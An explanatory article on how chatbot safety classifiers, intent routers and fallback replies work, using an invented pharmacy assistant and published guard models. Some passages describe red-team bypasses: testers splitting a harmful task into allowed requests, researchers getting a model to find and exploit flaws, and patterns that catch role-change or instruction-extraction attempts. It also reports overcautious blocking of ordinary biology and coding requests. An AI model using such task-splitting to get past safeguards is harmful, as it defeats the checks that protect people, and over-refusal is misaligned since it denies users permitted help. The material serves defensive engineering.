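# Input and output safety checks, intent routing and fallback responses in chatbots

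## How a chatbot's checks, router and fallback fit together

A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) usually includes other components besides the model. A *check*, also called a filter, guardrail or rail, is any component that inspects text and can stop, change or redirect it. An *input check* runs on the user's message and its context before the model answers. An *output check* runs on the model's answer, when it is complete or while the model is still generating it. A *router* chooses a script, a model or a person to answer. The *fallback* is what the system does instead of giving the normal answer when a check fires, the router has no clear choice or a component fails.

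Developers use checks, routers and fallback responses to keep harmful text out of the conversation and to keep the chatbot on its intended subject, so that a shop's assistant, for example, does not debate an election.

### One message through a pharmacy's assistant

This example uses an invented pharmacy chain and invented figures. The chain's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day. It refills prescriptions, gives opening hours, answers questions about over-the-counter medicines, and passes harder questions to a pharmacist on duty. One evening it receives the message "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?"

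Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in an overdose. A parent whose child has opened the packet might send those exact words, as might a person thinking of suicide or a nursing student the night before an exam. The parent needs an emergency line at once. The person at risk also needs help, and giving them a dose figure could do them real harm. The student wants the textbook answer.

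The message first passes the routine tests that any web service applies, such as a limit on length. The input check then scores it against the chain's categories of risk. For self-harm, the score is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chain blocks only at 0.90, so the message goes on, but it carries a warning flag to the next component because its score in this category is above 0.30. A check can do more than allow or block a message. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a freely downloadable safety classifier, lists allowing, blocking, logging, routing and escalating among the decisions such a classifier can inform.

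The router now assigns the message an *intent*, the system's label for what the user is trying to do, in this case "medicine safety question". It normally sends such questions to the model with the product leaflet. Because this message is flagged, the router also adds a stricter instruction telling the model to ask whether anyone has taken tablets, give the emergency contacts, and state no toxic quantity.

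If the model follows the instruction, the output check reads the question and draft together, finds no rule violations, and the user gets the reply. If the draft gives the emergency contacts but also estimates how many tablets would damage the liver, the doubt about who is asking matters much less, because the draft contains that number regardless. The output check scores the draft at 0.93, and the system discards it and sends the fallback, a prepared message with the emergency line and a button that connects the user to the pharmacist. Without a fallback, the user would see nothing. Google's guidance on safeguards tells developers to design for this case and notes that most popular chatbots use a canned apology.

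*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, describes these steps in the same order as the example. The message passes the input check, the dialogue system produces a response, and the user receives it only if it also passes the output check.

### Why add checks to a model that already refuses

Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, but one reason to add separate checks is that they are easier to change. Rebedea and colleagues point out that a developer cannot easily change behaviour trained into a model, and that each new rule added through training takes a large set of human-rated responses. A pharmacy chain that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it, but can edit its own checks the same afternoon that a rule changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI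 company Anthropic, uses a plain-language document of rules, called a "constitution", to generate training examples for the checks. When a new danger appears, the team revises the document and retrains the classifiers without changing the main model.

A general-purpose model's training also does not cover the chain's own policies, such as referring questions about doses for infants to a pharmacist. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) justifies separate safety classifiers on the grounds that a model's own safety training does not cover every risk specific to an application. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) says external classifiers are modular and easy to update, but argues that their fixed list of categories and finite set of labelled examples limit what they can catch, especially where the harm is subtle or the language is not English.

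The checks also work from different evidence, since the input check has only the request, while the output check has the text that would reach the user. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, treats these as two tasks because users generally ask for information and assistants provide it. Under its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, a text that gives information on methods breaks the rules. Once a user expresses an intent to self-harm, so does any reply that lacks links to health resources, however supportive it is. On a plain reading, the bare paracetamol question expresses no such intent and would pass, while an answer containing the number might well fail. Conversely, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to catch requests for disguised answers, which nobody could recognise as harmful from the answer alone.

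The last argument for using separate components is that they make different mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this strategy defence in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. Two experiments indicate the size of the gain. Rebedea and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful ones. With an input check and an output check, it blocked close to 99%, but also 2% of the helpful ones. Sharma and colleagues used a much harder test made up of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Their model alone refused 14% of these, while the guarded system refused over 95%. The checks also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They therefore helped much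 more against jailbreaks than against harmful prompts that the model's training already handled well.

Both results come from the developers of the checks, and the errors are less independent than the argument requires. Builders of safety classifiers often produce their training data with models that have themselves had safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tested nine such classifiers from six families and found that they could pass harmful content because it was worded like a refusal. Two classifiers trained on other data showed this weakness much less, which suggests that the training data causes it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but adds that some attacks still get through.

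### Three kinds of stop

A user may not get a proper answer for any of three reasons. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, distinguishes them by the form in which each reaches the developer's software.

A *validation error* means that the request failed a test of its form or admissibility. The server returns a code in the 400 range, the standard web signal for a faulty request. For example, a pharmacy customer would cause one by pasting in a medical file that exceeds the length limit. The error does not imply bad intent.

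A *classifier refusal* occurs when a separate check stops the model's response. Anthropic's service returns it with HTTP status 200 (success), `stop_reason` set to "refusal", and another field giving the policy category. The classifiers run while the model is writing, so the user may already have seen the start of an answer before it stops.

The third kind is a refusal written by the model. It arrives as ordinary text, with no field to distinguish it from any other reply. In the pharmacy example, the discarded draft was a classifier refusal. If the model had instead written that it could not discuss toxic amounts and given the emergency line, the output check would have classified the text as harmless and let it through.

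A dashboard that counts only server errors will show validation errors but miss both classifier refusals and refusals in the model's own words. Anthropic warns developers about missing classifier refusals this way. After a validation error, the chatbot should ask the user to shorten or correct the message. After a classifier refusal on Claude, the developer must remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue. A refusal in the model's own words is already a reply, and the developer can influence it only through the model's instructions.

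### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most checks that classify text produce a number, the *classifier score*, before they produce a decision. The score measures how strongly the text resembles the category in question. Llama Guard, for example, begins its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability of that first word. Each classifier has its own scale, so the developer has to test what a given score corresponds to. A score of 0.45 does not necessarily mean that 45 in 100 such messages are harmful.

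The *threshold* is the score above which the check acts. Whatever its value, every message or answer ends up in one of four cells.

| | The check flags it | The check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | True positive: the check stops a request for help with forging a prescription | False negative: the assistant helps with the forgery |
| **Harmless** | False positive: the check blocks a question about cough syrup | True negative: the customer gets an answer about cough syrup |

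A *false positive* is a harmless text that the check flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful text that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. How much either matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is truly harmful. If 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily messages are harmful (again an invented figure), the base rate is 0.1%. When harm is that rare, even a small false positive rate can make most flags false alarms.

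The paracetamol question is hard to place in the table because all three senders word it identically. No classifier can tell them apart from the sentence alone. Whether the message counts as "truly harmful" depends on a rule that the chain has to write.

Routers can use scores too, but they fall back when every score is low, whereas a safety check acts when a score is high. Google's *Intent matching* explains how Dialogflow, a platform for building chatbots, scores a message against each intent from 0.0 to 1.0. Dialogflow chooses the intent with the highest score if that score reaches the threshold, and otherwise falls back.

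### History

Fallback replies are older than chatbots built on large language models. In the earlier design, which Rebedea and colleagues summarise, one component extracted the intent and its details from the message, another tracked the state of the dialogue, and the reply came from a fixed set that a designer had written. Such a system could hardly say anything offensive, but it typically failed by misunderstanding the user. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three questions to a personal-finance assistant. The assistant recognises the first, about the user's balance. The other two are *out-of-scope messages*, which fit none of its intents. It mistakes one for a question it can handle and gives an unrelated response, but recognises the other as out of scope and sends a fallback. Dialogflow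 creates a fallback intent automatically, and one of its stock replies is "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" (Google, *Default intents*). *Saying No is An Art* (2020) objected that static replies like this are unengaging and leave users feeling unheard.

Chatbots that composed their own sentences had the opposite problem, because they could answer anything and were often trained on text from internet forums. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research used a classifier to check both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the bot gave a fixed, noncommittal reply or changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087.

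Xu and colleagues tested the subject-changing version on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot, with three judges rating each reply for safety. The unprotected model gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. Adding a standard safety classifier raised this to 87.2%, and a classifier also trained on about 5,000 hostile conversations raised it to 94.4%, though it had an advantage because its training data came from the same procedure as the test. People who compared the bots found the protected versions about as engaging as the original. The design would suit a pharmacy badly, though. Medical advice was on the list of topics to avoid, so a bot of this kind might have responded to the paracetamol question by changing the subject. The study also did not cover replies to people who mention self-harm.

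The same paper also argues against separate checks. An extra classifier needs more computing power and makes a model harder to share, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the classifier. The paper argues that, in the long run, safety should be part of the model, so its experiments included training the generator to produce the safe replies itself. Both approaches have stayed in use. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a model that had this "baked-in" training but was still deployed with an additional classifier to catch what the model missed.

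Two releases in 2023 made the classifier a component that other developers could reuse and adapt. NeMo Guardrails, released in October, combined the two traditions. Developers still write dialogue flows, but a language model labels the messages and can compose a response where no flow exists, while checks screen both input and output. Llama Guard was released in December. Its developers objected that existing moderation tools enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's words from an assistant's. Llama Guard is a *guard model*, a language model trained or instructed to label text as allowed or not under a written policy. The categories are part of its input, so a developer can replace them without retraining the model.

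### How current products package the parts

The large suppliers now sell or include checks, but they divide the work with their customers differently. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared four of them. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a paid layer in which the customer configures harm categories and thresholds. Google's Vertex AI lets customers adjust four categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material) with five threshold settings, and adds filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data that customers cannot configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and reports the refusal to the caller. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers call before or after the main model. Its toolkit for agents (models that use other software) includes checks on inputs, outputs and tool use, with optional human approval.

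If the pharmacy chain uses a separate moderation service, its own software must call the service, interpret the result and supply the fallback. Enforcement on the supplier's servers saves the chain from building the blocking itself, but the chain would still need a fallback for its customers, and Ansari describes Anthropic's version as opaque. Some products now include fallbacks. Anthropic, for example, lets developers have a refused request retried automatically on another Claude model. Vertex AI's adjustable categories include none specific to medicines, so the chain would have to supply any rule about paracetamol.

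## Writing the rules that the checks enforce

The pharmacy chain might begin with the aim "no dangerous medical help", but that phrase is too vague for anyone to label messages consistently. One employee would mark every question about overdoses as dangerous, another would mark only answers that contain a number, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to be inconsistent too. The chain has to break the aim into rules, each with five parts: a category, what it includes, what it excludes, some borderline examples, and the action the system takes.

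For the paracetamol question, the category could be "amounts of medicine that cause harm". It covers questions about how much would injure someone and replies that state such an amount. It excludes questions about the daily limit on the packet, although these also concern paracetamol and a number. The chain must decide how to treat borderline examples. "Can I take two more tonight?" is about the packet limit, while "I took ten, should I worry?" describes a possible overdose and needs a more urgent rule. For messages inside the category, the action is to give the careful answer described earlier, with emergency contacts and no toxic quantity.

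The rules behind *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly list, for each narrow type of harm, the words that harmful and innocent requests share and the innocent requests that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the innocent requests include those about fire investigation and fire-science teaching. Each broad area of harm also has a risk tier, which determines how much related material is allowed. The rules allow much less material related to chemical weapons than to drugs or fraud. Self-harm belongs to a tier called "sensitive", where the developers expect many false positives.

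### Why topic words make poor categories

The easiest way to define a category is to name a topic, but a classifier may then react to the topic's vocabulary, which *HaloGuard 1.0* calls a keyword shortcut. If every training message containing the word "suicide" is labeled "unsafe", a classifier can catch most of the harmful messages on that topic from the word alone, but it will also block people asking for support.

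At the pharmacy, a category called "overdose" would flag the frightened parent, and one called "forgery" could miss "Write a note from Dr Hale saying my mother needs sixty more tablets", which contains no suspicious word. "Help to obtain medicine by deception" describes the help requested, so it covers the note but not a customer asking why the pharmacy wants to see identification.

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with separate checks for cybersecurity and biology, drew complaints about this kind of error. The Context (2026) relays an interview in which Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security start-up Tolmo, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to set off the cybersecurity check. He thought the trigger seemed "keyword based", though he was guessing as an outside user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes trained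 classifiers and no word list, but a trained classifier can also learn from its examples to react to particular words.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous and useful research can look alike. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Meanwhile, people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results often got a less capable model. Blocking a whole topic may be defensible as a stopgap when the possible harm is catastrophic and most users ask about other things. The same rule would be useless for a pharmacy's chatbot because nearly all its users ask about medicines.

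### Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. Two of them are *dual use*, meaning that the knowledge or help serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Creating ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block every request |
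| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses); writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| **Benign use** | Writing secure code; analysing logs after an incident | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

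The main test is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but Anthropic blocks these anyway because they do so much harm in real attacks. IT Brief, a trade news site, describes the possible responses to a request as allowing, monitoring or blocking it.

Anthropic also lists related activities that these classifiers do not cover, including cheating in games, web scraping, and scams without malware. Separate classifiers block some of them, and Anthropic considers others harmless. Without this list, the people who label examples would have to guess whether a scam counts as a cybersecurity offence.

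The hardest distinction to draw was between low-risk and high-risk searches for software flaws. In July, finding a flaw counted as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and as high-risk if only Fable 5 could. This makes sense as policy, since blocking help that any rival gives protects hardly anyone. But the rule is hard for a classifier to apply, because the right label depends on what other models can do, which the conversation doesn't show and which changes whenever a rival releases a better model.

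The rule for Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a distinction that is easier to observe. Anthropic now allows users to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. Anthropic acknowledges that the new rule still blocks some people who have harmless reasons to look for flaws in a binary.

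### What the classifier cannot see

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. The text is poor evidence of either, since anyone can claim to have permission. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore adds claims of authorization to both harmful and harmless training examples, so that the claim alone does not affect the label.

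A user's purpose is also hard to see when a task arrives in pieces. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic for roughly 74 hours and never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers divided a task into requests that the rules allow, such as fixes and explanations. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would make these cases less serious, but they still show the limit of applying rules to one request at a time.

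Anthropic establishes authorization outside the classifier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, verifies people by their identity documents and organisations by their registration, then relaxes the checks according to one of three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing. Only organisations can apply, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.
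- Specialized Access covers the testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

The pharmacy can use a simpler version of this. When a pharmacist signs in with a staff account, the chain's software can identify them and apply a rule that permits toxic-dose figures. A customer who types "I'm a nurse" stays under the customers' rule.

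### The safety margin

Even with good rules, a classifier will misjudge some requests near the boundary. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the *safety margin*. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so fewer harmful ones do. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary may unlock only requests that were unlikely to do harm.

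The margin burdens people whose legitimate work is close to the line, in this case programmers and security staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic wanted to make its other abilities widely available. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, and an average can hide a much higher rate in one profession. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

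Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, found that they could do the same things, and concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

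If Anthropic's account is right, the margin worked, since the bypass unlocked nothing uniquely dangerous. But when a check deliberately blocks harmless requests, outsiders can mistake a bypass that unlocks them for a serious failure. In this case, the repair also put more of the burden on ordinary programmers. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cybersecurity abilities, although the company expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

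### Turning written rules into training data

The constitution, or rule document, that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons has a harmful list and a harmless list. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes describing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. It also includes creating a fake ID, which is harmful but outside this classifier's scope.

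A language model without refusal training writes requests that span both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out accidental refusals. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting some as jailbreaks, and they add ordinary harmless text. They then train the classifier on the labelled data.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping the pool of ordinary text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because a classifier that gives innocent chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to avoid blocking them, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

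*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a more systematic version of the same idea. It pairs each narrow type of harm with harmless examples that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose, for instance to a legal, historical or clinical one. Harmful and harmless examples also have to be balanced across languages. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to flag the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

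In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten its biology constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related interventions by about 85%.

A guard model such as Llama Guard reads the policy on every call, so an edit to the policy applies from the next message. That suits a pharmacy chain with no machine-learning staff. The drawback is that every distinction has to fit in the text the model processes on each call. When Sharma and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions of a classifier of this kind, its performance generally improved but still fell short of a smaller trained classifier, and each example made the input longer.

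The model's earlier training can also interfere with a written policy. Sharma and colleagues got worse classifiers when they started from a model that already had safety training. They suspect that such a model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas their rules covered only chemical weapons. They tested trained classifiers, but a guard model that only reads the policy could plausibly have the same problem. With either method, developers need to test whether the classifier follows the written rules.

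### A policy for the pharmacy

Suppose the chain chooses a guard model that reads the policy at each call. It could give the model the following rules, whose categories and examples are invented. Each row describes a kind of help, and the third column gives a similar request that belongs elsewhere.

| Help requested | Inside the category | Outside it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a product | "Does this cough syrup contain sugar?" | "How much can I give my baby?" | Allow |
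| Facts about medicines that can cause dependence | "How long does codeine withdrawal last?" | "How do I get codeine without a prescription?" | Allow and log, so that a pharmacist can review a sample |
| Amounts that cause harm, with no sign of an overdose or a plan to take one | "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?" | "What is the daily limit on the packet?" | Answer with care: ask whether anyone has taken tablets, give emergency contacts, state no toxic amount |
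| A change to the customer's own prescription | "Refill my inhaler" | "How do I clean my inhaler?" | Reroute to the refill form, which checks identity |
| A dose for an infant | "How much ibuprofen for a four-month-old?" | "Do you sell infant ibuprofen?" | Pass to the pharmacist |
| Help with a possible overdose or thoughts of self-harm | "My son has swallowed some of these" | "Where should I store these so my son can't reach them?" | Show the emergency number, then pass to the pharmacist |
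| Obtaining medicine by deception | "Write a note from my doctor for sixty more tablets" | "My prescription has expired. What now?" | Refuse, and explain how to get a valid prescription |
| Making illegal drugs from products on sale | "How do I turn this cold remedy into something stronger?" | "Why can I only buy two packs?" | Refuse |

Some messages match several rows. For example, "My baby swallowed paracetamol, how much is dangerous?" concerns a harmful amount, an infant and a possible overdose. The policy therefore needs an order of precedence that puts the emergency action first, whatever the other scores are.

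The chain can also give each row its own safety margin, because the harm from a false positive depends on the action. A wide margin makes sense for possible overdoses, because a false positive shows a customer an unnecessary phone number and takes a minute or two of the pharmacist's time. If the chain used the same margin for deception, the chatbot would refuse to help honest customers whose prescriptions have expired.

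## Checking the user's message before the model answers

Once the pharmacy chain has written its policy, it needs software to apply it to each incoming message. The fastest input checks look for fixed patterns of text and finish in under a millisecond. The slowest are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a label, which can take most of a second.

### Fixed patterns

A fixed pattern is a rule about which characters a message contains. Programmers usually write it as a *regular expression*, a compact notation for describing text. The message either matches or it doesn't, so the check produces no score.

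Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a health assistant for people with chronic illnesses that first checks each message against three sets of patterns. The first set matches attempts to change the model's role or extract its instructions. The second matches a crisis, which the developers define as a medicine's name near a word about self-harm. The third matches requests unrelated to health, such as writing code. The checks take less than 1 millisecond in total, and a match stops the message before it reaches the language model. After a crisis match, the patient sees their emergency contacts, while the other matches produce a brief refusal.

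The crisis pattern needs both a medicine name and a word about self-harm, so it ignores a customer who only names a painkiller. It would probably also miss "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?", which has no word about self-harm, and "I want to take the whole packet and never wake up", which names no medicine. Külçe and colleagues accept that people can easily avoid keyword rules by rephrasing, and that clinical words cause many false alarms. They use the patterns only for explicit signals and say the list of crisis words still needs paraphrases. They report no separate test of the patterns, so the paper doesn't show how many crises this stage misses.

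### Small text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can catch wording that nobody thought to list. In a common design, an *embedding model* turns the message into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to messages with similar meanings. A second, very small program then turns those numbers into probabilities.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a check for messages in Bangla, gives the arithmetic for the second step:

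p(y | x) = softmax(Wφ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the numerical description of message x, W and b are weights learned in training, and softmax rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the labels y add up to 1. The system refuses the message if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. If not, it sends the message for review when the uncertainty score, equal to 1 minus the highest probability of any label, is at least 0.45. It allows all other messages. For example, if a message gets 0.40 for "unsafe" and no label scores higher, the uncertainty is 0.60 and the message goes to review.

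These classifiers are fast. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the embedding took 35 ms and the quickest classifier about 2 ms. With a slightly slower classifier, the whole check had a median delay of 41 ms, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms. Some designs use a single small network for both steps. The fastest version of *Opir* (2026) had a median delay of 9 ms on texts of 1,024 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process.

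Small classifiers can also be nearly as accurate as much larger models on public tests. Researchers usually report an *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the check flags) into a score out of 100. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts for a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 89.4 for the best model in its comparison, which has 7 billion.

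### ECHO's learned classifier

Messages that pass ECHO's patterns go to a small classifier, which labels each one "safe" or "unsafe" and assigns it one of nine intents: general harmless question, medication, mild emotional stress, chronic condition, minor injury, acute medical risk, harmful treatment, manipulation, or self-harm risk. If the message is unsafe, the intent determines the response. For example, if the intent is acute medical risk, the response advises the user to seek emergency care, and if it is harmful treatment, the response recommends seeing a doctor. Safe messages go to the language model with their intent attached.

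The classifier starts from an embedding and adjusts it using 2,029 labelled examples. The developers linked examples that had the same label and similar meanings, then ran this update twice:

H(t+1) = 0.8 A H(t) + 0.2 H(0)

H(0) holds the original embeddings and A represents the links, so each round mixes in information from an example's neighbours while keeping part of the original. A further step pushes embeddings away from similar-looking examples in a different class. For instance, it separates a dangerous symptom from a harmless one described in the same terms. In training, the developers also gave extra weight to unsafe messages that the classifier missed.

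Külçe and colleagues tested it on 508 Turkish queries kept out of training. It classified 88.8% correctly, catching 90.6% of the unsafe queries and passing 87.0% of the safe ones. These rates imply that about half the queries were unsafe, a far higher share than a pharmacy would see, and that it missed roughly 24 unsafe queries and wrongly flagged roughly 33 safe ones. A plain classifier without the links got 87.4% right, or about seven fewer queries. The version with the links caught about twelve more unsafe queries but wrongly flagged about five more safe ones.

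The classifier did better overall than four general language models not trained for this task. The best of these, Llama 3.3 70B, got 85.6% right and needs far more computing power than the classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught slightly more unsafe queries than ECHO but wrongly flagged more safe ones.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for the nine intents, although the intent determines which emergency message a patient sees. It also lists clinical validation as future work. The dangers the classifier missed tended to be serious symptoms phrased as routine questions. This is worrying for a pharmacy, where a customer might ask about chest pain as casually as about opening hours.

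### Guard models

A guard model is slower but starts with a language model's broader knowledge of how people express things. Llama Guard established the design in 2023. A more recent example is Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen Team presented in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and released in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The version for complete texts works as follows:

1. The chatbot's software builds a prompt from a description of the task, the safety policy, a list of categories, the conversation, and the required format of the reply.
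2. The model generates a label for the user's latest message, which is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and names a category such as "Suicide & Self-Harm".
3. The software reads the label and acts on it. In strict mode it treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

As with Llama Guard, the probability of the label can serve as a score. The software looks up the probability that the model gives each label just before it writes one. With two labels, the score is p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)). With three, the developer has to decide whether the middle label counts as safe or unsafe. Suppose the model gives the paracetamol question 0.55 for "safe", 0.35 for "controversial" and 0.10 for "unsafe" (invented figures). The score is 0.45 if "controversial" counts as unsafe, as in the opening example, and 0.10 if it counts as safe.

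The Qwen Team defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. To find examples, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair of models labelled the half it was not trained on, and the team marked an example "controversial" when the pair's two labels differed.

The 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on English prompts show how much the middle label matters:

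| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The report's average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test. A developer who has to choose one mode would average about 86 with either, slightly below the 87.0 reported for a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Most of the variation comes from how people labelled the tests. The labels in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, are more permissive than those in Aegis. A high F1 score therefore partly reflects how closely the model's policy matches the test's, so the pharmacy would need a test set labelled under its own policy.

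In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of them. Its scores were also poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.14 between its confidence and its accuracy. Lek and colleagues attribute both problems to training the model only to predict a single label, which lets it rely on keywords as shortcuts.

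Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how well each label explains the whole text:

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the message better. To estimate the two terms, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label. By default, it does this three times for each label, so one score takes six reconstructions. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts, and its average calibration gap was 0.09. It was slightly worse than Qwen3Guard at ranking texts by risk.

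Guard models also miss meanings that vary by place. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the example of a Chinese word that commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere. They retrained a version of Llama Guard on about 16,000 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese users, and raised its F1 score by 28.9 points out of 100. Local slang and the mixing of Taiwanese Hokkien with Mandarin caused many of the errors in existing models. A guard model that officially supports a language may therefore still misread messages from a particular pharmacy's customers.

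The delay is modest on suitable hardware. In *Opir*'s tests, an NVIDIA guard model with 8 billion parameters took about 98 ms to check 1,024 tokens. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) states that such models take seconds on an ordinary processor, so in practice they need a graphics processor (GPU).

Qwen3Guard learned its own policy from 1.19 million examples, so the pharmacy's table of rules would fit better with a model built to accept a customer's policy, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

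### Models that reason about the policy

Some guard models write out their reasoning before choosing a label, which helps when a rule has exceptions. For example, a model classifying "I took ten, should I worry?" has to recognize that the customer is describing something that has already happened.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. The larger one reached an F1 of 82.9 on a moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022, and 79.3 on ToxicChat. In a harder internal test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, and the much bigger general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole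 answer count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right 47% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning models. It recommends the reasoning models for subtle subjects, for developers who lack enough examples, and when a clear explanation matters more than speed (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). The explanation may be wrong, since the written reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy. A developer can use the final label's probability as a score, but the model's reasoning usually favours one answer by then, so the probability may be a poor measure of how close the case was.

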